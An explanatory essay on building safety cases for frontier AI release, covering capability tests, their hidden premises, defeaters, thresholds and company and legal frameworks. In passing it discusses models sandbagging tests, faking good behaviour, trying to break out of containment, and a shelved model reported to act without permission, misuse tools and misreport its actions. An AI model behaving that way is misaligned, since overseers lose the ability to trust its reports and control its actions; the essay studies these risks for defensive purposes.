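# Using dangerous-capability test results in safety cases for AI release, and recording what could defeat the argument

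## What a safety case is and where a capability test fits in it

A safety case is an organised argument for believing that people can use a system safely enough for a particular purpose and in a particular setting, together with the evidence behind each step. In the United Kingdom, companies that run nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, because a regulator can stop them from operating without an adequate one. Since 2024, researchers and some developers have been adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models. For frontier AI, the decision is usually whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections.

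The main premise of an AI safety case is often the result of a capability test, such as a test of whether the model can help a novice break into a computer network. If the model clearly can't, many other concerns no longer apply. Much of the difficulty is in judging whether a test result is strong enough evidence to rule them out.

### From reactors to AI models

Safety cases started in British nuclear regulation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965. The Nuclear Installations Act of that year required every nuclear plant to have a licence. One of the standard licence conditions requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case (Wilkinson, *Safety Cases*, 2002).

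Other industries mostly adopted safety cases after a disaster. An explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and a panel of experts then worked out a strategy for controlling such hazards. Their ideas shaped the European directive that followed the 1976 disaster at Seveso in Italy, and from 1984 British manufacturers with dangerous substances on site had to write a safety report. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases later. The Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 men in 1988, Lord Cullen's inquiry endorsed safety cases, and regulations followed in 1992. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reviews those regulations.

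An older style of rule told companies exactly what to do. A 1965 regulation, for example, banned the use of a power press after its tools were set until an appointed person had tested every safety device on it. Under a safety case regime, the operator itself works out what could go wrong and defends its precautions to a regulator that can reject them. Wilkinson adds that some prescription survives, because the operator must comply with its own case once the regulator accepts it.

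Two papers brought the idea to frontier AI in 2024. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) looked for arguments a developer could use to justify the belief that an advanced AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Later that year, in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) described what a safety case would contain and how companies and regulators might use it. Both groups justified the proposal by citing the method's long use in other industries. The idea spread quickly. Feakins and colleagues trace the influence of the two papers to the definitions in the International AI Safety Report, and the influence of the wider work to the safety policies of the developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

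### Four parts, and a way to draw them

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope, and illustrate each part with an imaginary model. The scope describes the system (a trillion-parameter model, open to anyone with a free online account) and the conditions under which the case holds. One condition is a buffer for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model. Once progress has used up the buffer, the developer must write a new case. The objective is to keep the chance that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model is too weak to cause such harm because it crosses none of a set of red lines for dangerous abilities. The developer would offer as evidence expert opinion on where the red lines should lie, test results, a report from outside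 attackers and a forecast of later gains. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that such a case would be good enough.

In a safety case, the developer has to show that the system is safe enough. A folder of test reports could hold the same material without making that argument. Following a standard or running the best available tests is not enough to show that the system is safe. The system is also assumed to be unsafe until the developer argues convincingly otherwise, so an inconclusive test counts against release.

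Engineers often lay out the reasoning in a safety case using a notation called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about some property of the system. Evidence establishes facts, and an argument is the rule for inferring a larger claim from facts or smaller claims. The top claim is the statement that the whole case is meant to establish. A realistic example, from the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), is that it is safe to restart a reactor with its graphite in its current condition and run it for a set number of years.

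For AI, take a worry that *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) uses as its running example, that a model might enable software developers with no security expertise to attack critical infrastructure. A small piece of the case, drawn in words, could look like this:

- Top claim: releasing the model on the company's website will not enable such people to attack critical infrastructure.
  - Argument: list the routes that they could take and deal with each in turn. Side-claim: the list is complete.
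    - Sub-claim, one of several: the model cannot get them through the route that begins with breaking into an industrial network.
      - Evidence: volunteers with the same background, using the model, failed to break into a practice network. Side-claim: the practice network is no harder to break into than a real one.

The argument depends on its side-claims, which are statements that must hold for a step in the argument to be valid. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for autonomous vehicles and similar systems, acknowledge that outlines often omit side-claims for brevity, but say a real case would have to state and justify them. They also name several standard steps for building a case. One is decomposition, which splits a claim into routes. Another is substitution, in which a claim about one thing stands in for a claim about an equivalent thing.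 A dangerous-capability test nearly always enters a safety case through substitution, as when the practice network stands in for a real network. If the two things are not equivalent in the way that matters, the test evidence does not support the claims above it.

Goal Structuring Notation, the other common scheme, uses a flow chart of goals and the strategies for meeting them to show much the same tree. Neither scheme makes a weak argument stronger. The Office for Nuclear Regulation warns its inspectors that a detailed structure can give an illusion of rigour, a warning based partly on the review of the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft.

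### What the test measures

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, a task that could cause severe harm. Testers usually can't run the harmful task itself, so they give the model a proxy task that is safe to run and whose result serves as evidence about the dangerous ability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes several forms of evaluation. In an agent test, the model is given tools and attempts activities that an attack might require. In a human uplift trial, people attempt a difficult task with the model's help, and the testers measure how far they get. An uplift trial takes more effort, but it is most useful when nobody can infer from simpler tests how much the model would help a particular kind of attacker.

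Clymer and colleagues gave some early examples of capability tests, using tasks that are modest by the standards of 2026. To check whether a model could help terrorists develop a bioweapon, testers might see whether it answers more than half of a set of related questions correctly. To check whether it could earn money and spread across the internet by itself, they might see whether it can open an account on an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

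A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger protections or a halt. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* arrives at one by starting with the decision that somebody has to make, then identifying the relevant threats, the abilities a model would need for those threats, and the level at which an ability becomes dangerous. The threshold describes an ability in the world ("enables a novice to attack a power grid") and is often abstract, whereas testers have a score and a pass mark on a proxy task. People often say that a model "scored below the threshold", which mistakenly treats the pass mark as the threshold.

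Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object that an aircraft engine is safe because of careful decisions throughout its development, whereas AI safety cases tend to rest on a developer's failure to find anything wrong at the end. The objection has merit, since a developer who altered the training process to limit a model's knowledge of weapons has evidence worth putting in the case. But Lee and colleagues explain why tests will probably remain central. Engineers don't build a large model's abilities line by line to a specification. The abilities come out of training, so the developer can't read them from a design and has to discover them afterwards.

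### The premises behind a low score

"The model scored below the threshold, so we may release it" is an argument that leaves out most of its premises. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual routine, in which developers assess the threats, design proxy tasks, try to get the model to do them, and hold the model back if it succeeds. The unstated inference is that a model that fails the tasks probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to deploy. That inference rests on roughly six premises, drawn from the paper's list of assumptions and from the two founding papers.

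1. The list of threats is complete. If the developer has missed a route to harm, nobody has tested for it.
2. The threshold is in the right place. Buhl and colleagues insist that following a company's own safety policy is not enough: the developer must also explain why models below the threshold are safe enough to release in the chosen way.
3. A model that fails the proxy task would also fail at the real one.
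4. The pass mark corresponds to the threshold. The authors of *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), a worked template for cyberattacks, make the adequacy of tasks and pass marks a claim in its own right.
5. The testers got the model's best performance out of it, by prompting, tools or further training. This effort is called elicitation, and it can fail because the testers lacked skill or because the model was sandbagging, that is, deliberately underperforming.
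6. The result stays true for as long as the release lasts, even as users modify the model or write better software around it.

The third premise is easy to get backwards. D is the claim that the model can do the dangerous thing, and P is the claim that it can do the proxy task. The developer has observed not-P and wants to conclude not-D. That inference is valid only if D implies P, meaning that a model able to do the dangerous thing could also do the proxy task. Resemblance between the tasks is not enough. If a novice could succeed by having the model adapt a published tool, the model's failure to write such a tool from scratch is very weak evidence for not-D. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) also cautions that proxy results do not always predict what happens when humans and AI systems make real decisions together.

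Clymer and colleagues point out that it is easier to prove that a model has an ability than to prove that it lacks one. One success is enough to prove the ability, but proving its absence means ruling out every better prompt, tool and training run that the testers didn't try.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers with enough expertise about the likely attackers could justify the premises about threats, proxies and elicitation when the danger is human misuse. They see no clear way to do so when the danger is an AI system acting by itself, because it might find routes to harm that no human would think of. Without that justification, they argue, a test result supports no conclusion beyond the specific tests. That seems right for a model close to having dangerous capabilities, but too strict for one far from having them. Clymer and colleagues allow for a margin of safety: if a model fails even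 much easier versions of a task, the premises can be somewhat wrong without changing the conclusion. Nobody needs a perfect list of threats to be confident that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, will not cause a catastrophe. But the margin shrinks as models improve, so people deciding whether to release a new frontier model can't count on having one.

### Four types of argument

A low score on a dangerous-capability test supports only one of the four kinds of safety argument that Clymer and colleagues describe. They illustrate all four by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond.

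Four kinds of argument can support the claim that an AI system is safe, and each resembles a reason to believe that a diamond is safe from a robber. The inability argument is that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with no safeguards, just as an infant could not steal the diamond. The safeguards argument, which the paper calls by the narrower name "control argument", is that the model may be capable of the harm, but protections such as monitoring and restricted access prevent it, as jail would stop a robber. The trustworthiness argument is that the model reliably behaves as its developers intend, like someone who could steal the diamond but doesn't. The deference argument is that a trusted AI adviser, like a head of security vouching for the diamond, judges another system safe, and the human decision-makers accept its judgement because it is at least as reliable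 as their own.

"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" predicts that developers will rely in turn on arguments from inability, control, trustworthiness and deference to AI advisors as models grow more powerful. It rates capability evaluations as practical and potentially strong evidence, but less useful for more capable models, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. Buhl and colleagues likewise expected inability to be the natural argument for early safety cases but unlikely to work for later ones.

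Capability tests are still useful when the inability argument no longer holds, but testers need to measure something different. A safeguards argument depends on the premise that neither the users nor the model can get around the protections, which is a claim about capability. One of the trustworthiness arguments that Clymer and colleagues sketch also starts from a lack of ability, because a model that lacks certain skills cannot be faking good behaviour while it waits for a chance to misbehave.

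### Two kinds of defeater

The conclusion of any of these arguments can be false even when all the evidence is genuine, and a new fact can remove support that looked solid. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is the possibility of unexpected turbulence higher up.

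The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence does not support the claim, whether or not the claim is true. Suppose a wall looks red to a visitor. If the owner mentions that she painted it white this morning, the visitor has a rebutting defeater for the belief that the wall is red. If the visitor instead notices that the only lamp in the room gives off red light, that is an undercutting defeater. The wall may still be red, but its appearance is no longer good evidence of that, because a white wall would also look red in that light.

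In the earlier example, volunteers failed to break into the practice network. If an outside team later coaches a novice through a realistic break-in using only the model, that rebuts the sub-claim, and the developer has to change the model, add safeguards or give up the claim. If an engineer instead finds that a fault in the test software cut off the model's longer answers, this doesn't show that the model is dangerous, but the low score is no longer evidence that it isn't. The developer then has to repair the test and run it again. Most of the six premises fail in this second way. Weak elicitation, a badly chosen proxy or a sandbagging model makes the evidence worthless, though the claim may still be true. A developer who looks only for examples of dangerous behaviour can therefore miss these problems entirely.

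Bloomfield and colleagues recommend drawing undercutting defeaters into the structure of the case, next to the steps they threaten. Some of these defeaters concern time more than testing. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a case for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code. The challenges discussed include the model becoming more capable during the period the claim covers, and code that has already shipped in products.

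## Deciding what the case must show

A developer can't choose tests or look for defeaters until it has written down the claim it wants to establish, and the right claim depends on the decision to be made. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, lets anyone download the model and alter it. If the company instead offers the model through an API, an online connection to its own computers, it can watch users and cut them off. Buhl and colleagues count both as deployment, but a claim that is true of the API may be false of the download. Decisions to continue a training run or to let employees use a model that the public can't use may also need a safety case.

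Buhl and colleagues define a system as "safe enough" if it does not pose unacceptable risk. This works as a definition, but it is too vague to be a top claim, because a developer could get almost any test result and still call the risk acceptable. A usable top claim specifies the system, the setting and users, the harm, the point of comparison and the period covered.

### Filling in the claim

Suppose the developer in the earlier example starts by claiming that "the model does not pose a serious cyber risk". "The model" could mean the trained network by itself, the network with a web browser and other tools, or the finished product with filters that block dangerous requests. If a critic connects the model to hacking tools and it breaks into a practice network, the developer can reply that the claim was about the trained network alone. If another critic gets the same result by removing the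 filters, the developer can reply that it was about the finished product. When the developer can change what the claim covers after each failure, no test can refute it, so passing a test doesn't support it either.

Safety engineers deal with this by drawing a system boundary. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that whatever the designer controls usually goes inside the boundary and the rest counts as the system's environment. Some risks never come up in the argument if the boundary is too small, and the developer has to answer for risks it can't do anything about if the boundary is too large. Long doubts that engineers can apply the method to highly capable AI without first solving some hard scientific problems. Even so, a developer can at least write down which version of the model it means, which tools come with it and whether the claim relies on the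 filters.

Whether a model reaches a danger threshold can depend on the tools it has. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous abilities, sets a "High" and a "Critical" threshold for each kind. One way for a model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, with tools but without human help. A developer that tests the model only without tools can't show that it is below this threshold.

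The users are just as easy to leave vague. According to Long, safety engineers usually argue about intended use and leave adversaries out. A developer worried about misuse has to specify which adversaries it has in mind. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns help to "novices", which OpenAI defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, a narrower group than the word suggests. If testers recruit people who have never worked in a laboratory and all of them fail, a biology graduate might still have succeeded.

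The setting also determines how many people will try to misuse the model. Suppose each malicious user has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster with the model's help. A limited trial that lets in ten such users by mistake carries a risk of about 1 in 10,000. An open release that attracts 1,000 of them carries a risk of about 1 in 100, though the model and the test results are the same. A claim that leaves out the scale of the release doesn't distinguish between these two releases.

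"Serious" can be defined in different ways, and OpenAI alone has published two definitions of severe harm. Under its older *Preparedness Framework*, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage or losses in a single incident. A cyberattack on hospitals that killed 200 people would be severe under the second definition but not the first. The choice of definition also affects which tests are suitable. Shutting down a national grid takes different skills from shutting down one water plant, so a practice network that represents the plant fairly well may represent the grid poorly.

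The period a claim covers is the easiest field to forget. OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may later do, since prompting and the software around models keep improving. A result from December is therefore better evidence about January than about the following December. If the claim has no end date and a novice uses the model to attack a power company three years after release, nobody can tell whether the claim was false or had expired. A developer that offers a model through an API can make a claim for a year, then renew it or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a claim about an open release has to hold for as long as people keep copies, which is much harder to support.

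### Absolute risk and added risk

The remaining field is the comparison. Let r₀ be the yearly chance of a severe attack without the release, and r₁ the chance with it. A claim about absolute risk is that r₁ is below some limit, and a claim about added risk is that r₁ − r₀ is below some limit. If r₀ is 2%, r₁ is 2.3% and both limits are 1%, the release fails the absolute test but passes the added-risk test. A developer that hasn't specified the comparison in advance can choose the more flattering one after seeing the results.

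There is a good argument for counting only the risk that a model adds. A developer controls that added risk, but not the risk that already exists. Under an absolute limit, a harmless model could fail because terrorists were already dangerous. Uplift trials also measure added risk, at least roughly, by comparing a group that works with the model to a control group that works without it.

If each developer compares its model with the world just before release, the baseline can rise with every release. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack starts at 2%, and ten releases in a row each add 0.3 percentage points. All ten stay within a one-point limit on the increase, but together they raise the chance to 5%. If every developer had measured from the original 2%, the fourth release would have failed, because it would have brought the total increase to 1.2 points.

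OpenAI guards against this by fixing the baseline's date. Its threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before the public had today's chatbots. For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline is 2024. The drawbacks of a fixed date grow over time. A control group would have to work without anything released since 2021, which becomes more artificial each year. Some of the uplift would also come from abilities that other companies' models already offer, and holding back the new model would not remove that part.

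A developer could give results against both baselines, since neither answers every question. The 2021 baseline is better for judging how much danger AI has added altogether, and today's is better for judging what would change if this company delayed this release. A developer that gives only the comparison with today should at least admit that its rivals could make the same argument.

### A vague claim made precise

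With the fields filled in, "the model does not pose a serious cyber risk" might become:

> For twelve months after release, version 4 of the model will not enable people who can program but have no security training to carry out an attack on a power, water or transport operator that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The claim covers only attacks that these people could not have carried out with the tools available to the public on 1 January 2026. It applies to the model as offered on the company's website and through its API, with web browsing and code execution switched on, and it holds even if users get past the model's filters. It lapses early if the company retrains the model, gives it new tools or publishes its weights.

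This wording is clumsier, but testers can work out from it whom to recruit, what to switch on, and what the control group may use. Critics can also see what would count against the claim. It would be a serious problem for the claim if a programmer with no security training used the model to plan and rehearse a realistic attack on a water company, but not if a professional hacker did the same. The sentence about filters makes this an inability claim, so the testers must remove the filters or get round them. A developer that wanted to rely on the filters would delete that sentence and then have to test the filters.

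A precise claim can still be insufficient. The company still has to address the threat from the professional hacker before it releases the model. A developer can make any claim easy to prove by narrowing it, for example to a very inexperienced attacker or a very short period. Reviewers should first check that the claim, together with any companion claims, covers enough to support the release decision.

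### Numerical and qualitative thresholds

The words "will not" in the rewritten claim are still too strong if they mean that the chance is zero. Roger Grosse (2024), who sketched safety case arguments for Anthropic's alignment blog, thinks it is probably infeasible to guarantee mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world. Ideally, he would like a safety case to conclude with a bound on the probability of catastrophe, which is a numerical risk threshold such as "less than 1 in 10,000 per year". A qualitative threshold describes in words the situation the developer wants to rule out, as OpenAI does with its High and Critical levels.

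Numerical thresholds let people compare a yearly probability with the risk from a dam or a reactor. They also let people add up risks. A company that will accept a total risk of 1 in 10,000 can divide it among biological weapons, cyberattacks and everything else, and check whether the parts exceed the total. This is nearly impossible with thresholds stated in words, which are also open to interpretation. OpenAI's thresholds, for example, depend on whether assistance is "meaningful" and whether targets are "reasonably hardened". If novices with the model completed 30% more of the steps in a trial than novices without it, two reviewers could agree on every fact about the trial and still disagree about whether 30% is meaningful, and they would be having this argument just when the company wanted to launch.

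The case against using numbers is that nobody knows how to get them. Suppose an analyst guesses that 20 groups a year will seriously attempt an attack and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success with the model. That gives a yearly risk of about 2%. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which seems an optimistic margin of error, the yearly risk could be anywhere from 1 in 5,000 to about 87%. Testing alone can't narrow this range enough. To show with 95% confidence that novices succeed less than once in 1,000 tries, testers would need about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes, and these would still measure success at the proxy task rather than the attack. Such trials could not come close to showing that a model meets a requirement to stay below one in ten million, like the one in Buhl and colleagues' imaginary case.

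A qualitative threshold is usually closer to something testers can observe. They can watch a novice work on a practice network, but nobody can observe a yearly probability of catastrophe. Qualitative thresholds can include numbers, as long as the numbers describe the ability. One version of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research is that a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. This threshold measures speed and doesn't require an estimate of how likely a disaster is.

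In practice companies combine probability estimates with qualitative thresholds. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it makes the final decision about a threshold through a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. That is probably the best approach available for now. A rough probability estimate helps companies decide where to set the qualitative threshold and exposes assumptions such as the 20 groups a year, but a release shouldn't depend on whether the estimate is 0.9% or 1.1%. A weak argument can also produce a very small probability, so including a number in the claim doesn't settle how far to trust the argument.

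### Who has to accept the argument

A British nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator before it can run a plant. By contrast, under all the main frameworks and laws on frontier AI at the end of 2026, the company that built the model decides whether its own argument for release is good enough. Some of them give a government ways to intervene afterwards.

OpenAI has gone furthest in describing how a failed argument would stop work, but its description concerns training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, the company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for high scores. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star"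 and doubts that such cases can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, describes how OpenAI reviews the safety case for a training run. Once the case is ready, a colleague writes a dissent that looks for flaws in it and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company should be ready to pause every affected run at once. The senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case, and OpenAI intends this to count in performance reviews.

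These rules are strong on paper, since a single unconvinced reviewer can stop a run. But all the reviewers work for OpenAI, and the company was still putting the rules into practice when it published them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also points out that the guidelines don't apply to internal or external deployment. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the power to stop a run isn't concentrated at one level of management.

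OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The safety claim changes from stage to stage. During research, OpenAI can't yet rely on the model to behave well, so the argument rests mostly on containment. The company cuts the training cluster off from the internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. As more people get access, the argument depends more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the product. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group only recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice. That framework may soon be replaced,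 since the company was preparing a new version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

Safety evidence did stop one release. On the day it published the training guidelines, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. In tests it sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, or used outside tools when that might be unsafe. It was also less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about which actions it had taken. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*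 describes progress on "laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task gets difficult, but OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

The reported problems were all failures of trustworthiness, not dangerous capabilities as the *Preparedness Framework* defines them. A safety case that covered only what the model could do for an attacker might have missed them. OpenAI had already rated the earlier GPT-6 Astra "critical" in cybersecurity, and that model was on the market.

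The decision is decent evidence that bad test results can block a release at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that they would block one the company badly wanted. According to thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, treated the decision as part of the normal course of business, on the grounds that the model would not have been good for users. A model that ignores its users' limits and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a safety problem, so a harder test would be a model that customers loved and only the safety team objected to. The public also can't tell how close the decision was, because the reported results compare the model with its predecessor and don't include a pass mark.

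Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties the safety case to release more directly. In its 2025 version, a model that reaches one of the company's "critical capability levels" for misuse can go to outside users only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. Those bodies include the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. A failed argument would therefore block the release, but the people judging it are again part of the company that wants to release the model. DeepMind has also published one such safety case.

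Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, from 2026, relies on risk reports, which gather the evidence for and against serious risk without having to conclude that the system is safe. An unfavourable report therefore doesn't automatically stop a release. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objects that this version abandons Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi lists this objection among several complaints to which Anthropic's chief executive replied. People disagree about whether a candid risk report is better than a safety case that has to reach a favourable conclusion.

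The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a safety case by law. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs must decide whether the model's most serious risks are acceptable (a "risk acceptance determination") and may go ahead only if they are. It explains its reasoning in a model report to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI describes how it does this in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. If the risk that remains after safeguards is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further protections. If the risk is acceptable, it records why, along with foreseeable conditions under which the justification might stop holding. This record is very close to a top claim with a list of its main defeaters. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report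 before release, but the Commission can later restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires less argument. According to TensorFeed's outline, it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The state doesn't approve the framework or license the model, but the developers must follow what they publish, and the attorney general can seek penalties if they don't. OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high therefore has some legal force in California, even though OpenAI decides how much risk is too much.

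New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. It would have banned a developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's, with duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

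## Connecting the threat to the test result, step by step

Connecting a precise claim about attacks on power and water companies to a test score takes several steps. *Safety case template for frontier AI*, published by Arthur Goemans and colleagues in November 2024, gives a worked example. They worked at either the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, or the British government institute that tests frontier models, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). The template is an inability argument about cyberattacks, written for an imaginary model. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* presents it as a proof of concept.

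The full template has many branches. One path through it, from the top claim about cyber risk down to a test result, runs roughly like this:

1. Deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The system would not uplift attackers who use conventional methods, even without safeguards.
3. It would not uplift a technical non-expert who wants to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
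4. It cannot score above the pass marks on exercises in finding and exploiting such weaknesses.
5. It cannot do so in one particular setup, an automated test with a human helping.
6. In that test, it did not score above the pass mark.

Goemans and colleagues sort attackers into seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skills to a well-resourced nation state. Here, a model "uplifts" an attacker only if it lets them operate at the level of a higher tier.

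### From cyber risk to a single attacker

Claim 1 would be part of a larger case that the system is safe overall. A developer would reach it by decomposition, splitting the total risk into domains such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The side-claim is that no major domain is missing and that the risks, each acceptable alone, are still acceptable together. Goemans and colleagues expect developers to support the side-claim with assessments by outsiders, including governments, or with standard engineering hazard analyses.

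The step between claims 1 and 2 is another decomposition. It divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which testers can list and rehearse, and novel ones, which they can't. The side-claim is that these two groups include every attack that matters. The template gives no evidence for this because it treats conventional and novel as opposites, which would make the claim true by logic. But its definitions don't quite make them opposites. A conventional attack uses techniques that are well understood and currently observed, while a novel attack uses methods that are currently unknown. A technique that researchers have described but no criminal has tried fits neither definition. A developer could fix this by defining "novel" as everything that isn't conventional, though its plans for novel attacks would then have to cover more attacks.

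The definition of uplift leaves a bigger gap, because it counts only a move to a higher tier. Suppose a criminal who used to send 100 personalised scam emails a week uses the model to send 10,000. There may be far more victims, but claim 2 can still be true because the criminal uses the same method and skill and so stays in the same tier. A well-resourced nation state is already in the top tier, so by definition no model can uplift it. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the problem of scale and call for a better account of uplift that includes larger and more frequent attacks. Until a developer has such an account, it needs an extra claim about volume to get from claim 2 to claim 1.

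To get from claim 2 to claim 3, the developer breaks conventional attacks down into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. The attacker in this branch is someone like a data analyst, with some technical background, little or no knowledge of security, a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to work. The method is finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an outsider enter or damage a system. The target is infrastructure such as energy or water supply. The side-claim is that the developer has chosen the right risk models, and the evidence would be threat research by recognised authorities or an outside review of the developer's own research.

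Even a short list of attackers, targets and methods produces many risk models. The template has seven tiers of attacker and three types of target (ordinary, critical, and critical with strengthened defences), and it gives three examples of methods: exploiting vulnerabilities, writing malware and sending targeted scam emails. That already makes 63 combinations, and no developer will run a careful set of tests for each one.

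### If the model fails the easiest threat

The template proposes testing at least the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated abilities. Goemans and colleagues reason that a system that can't help with these is unlikely to be a serious concern anywhere else. AISI says such a system is "very likely" to be incapable of more difficult actions too.

This inference works if any model that could help with a harder attack could also help with an easier one. That is plausible for similar tasks, since a model that can find a subtle flaw in a program can usually find an obvious one. It is less plausible across different methods of attack, since a model could be very bad at exploiting software but very good at writing a convincing phishing email to a power company's accountant.

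AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) notes that AI struggles with some tasks that humans do quickly, yet easily completes others that humans find hard. Developers naturally rank threats by how hard they are for people, so a model could fail at the threat they rank easiest and succeed at one in the middle of the ranking.

Even if the developer ranks the attacks correctly, the least skilled attacker may not be the one who benefits most. Suppose a model lists ten possible flaws in a program, and only one is real. A data analyst may not know which one to pursue, while an experienced hacker could check all ten in an afternoon and find the real one. A test with data analysts would show no uplift, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the hacker gets none either.

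*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives some support to this worry. It uses expert estimates to compare the expected harm from several kinds of attack with and without AI. Phishing by the least skilled attackers showed the largest proportional increase from current AI, as the template would lead one to expect, but otherwise there was no clear, strong relationship between the attacker's ability and the increase in risk. The estimated risk fell in one espionage scenario and one ransomware scenario. These are modelled estimates, not observations of real attackers, so they can't refute the inference, but they don't show the steady pattern that would justify testing only the bottom tier.

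A developer could protect itself with fairly little effort by testing one easy threat for each method and including at least one skilled user. These additions probably wouldn't change the conclusion for a model that fails everything by a wide margin. They matter for a model that solves some of the exercises, because a single low score is then much weaker evidence about the other 62 combinations.

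### Threats missing from the list

The same step is also weak because the list may omit a threat that is easier than any it includes. Goemans and colleagues say that uncertainty about completeness is perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, for instance, so a developer may need a national cybersecurity agency to tell it whether its list is missing any threats. The template also covers only human attackers who use AI, and leaves autonomous attacks by AI systems to future research.

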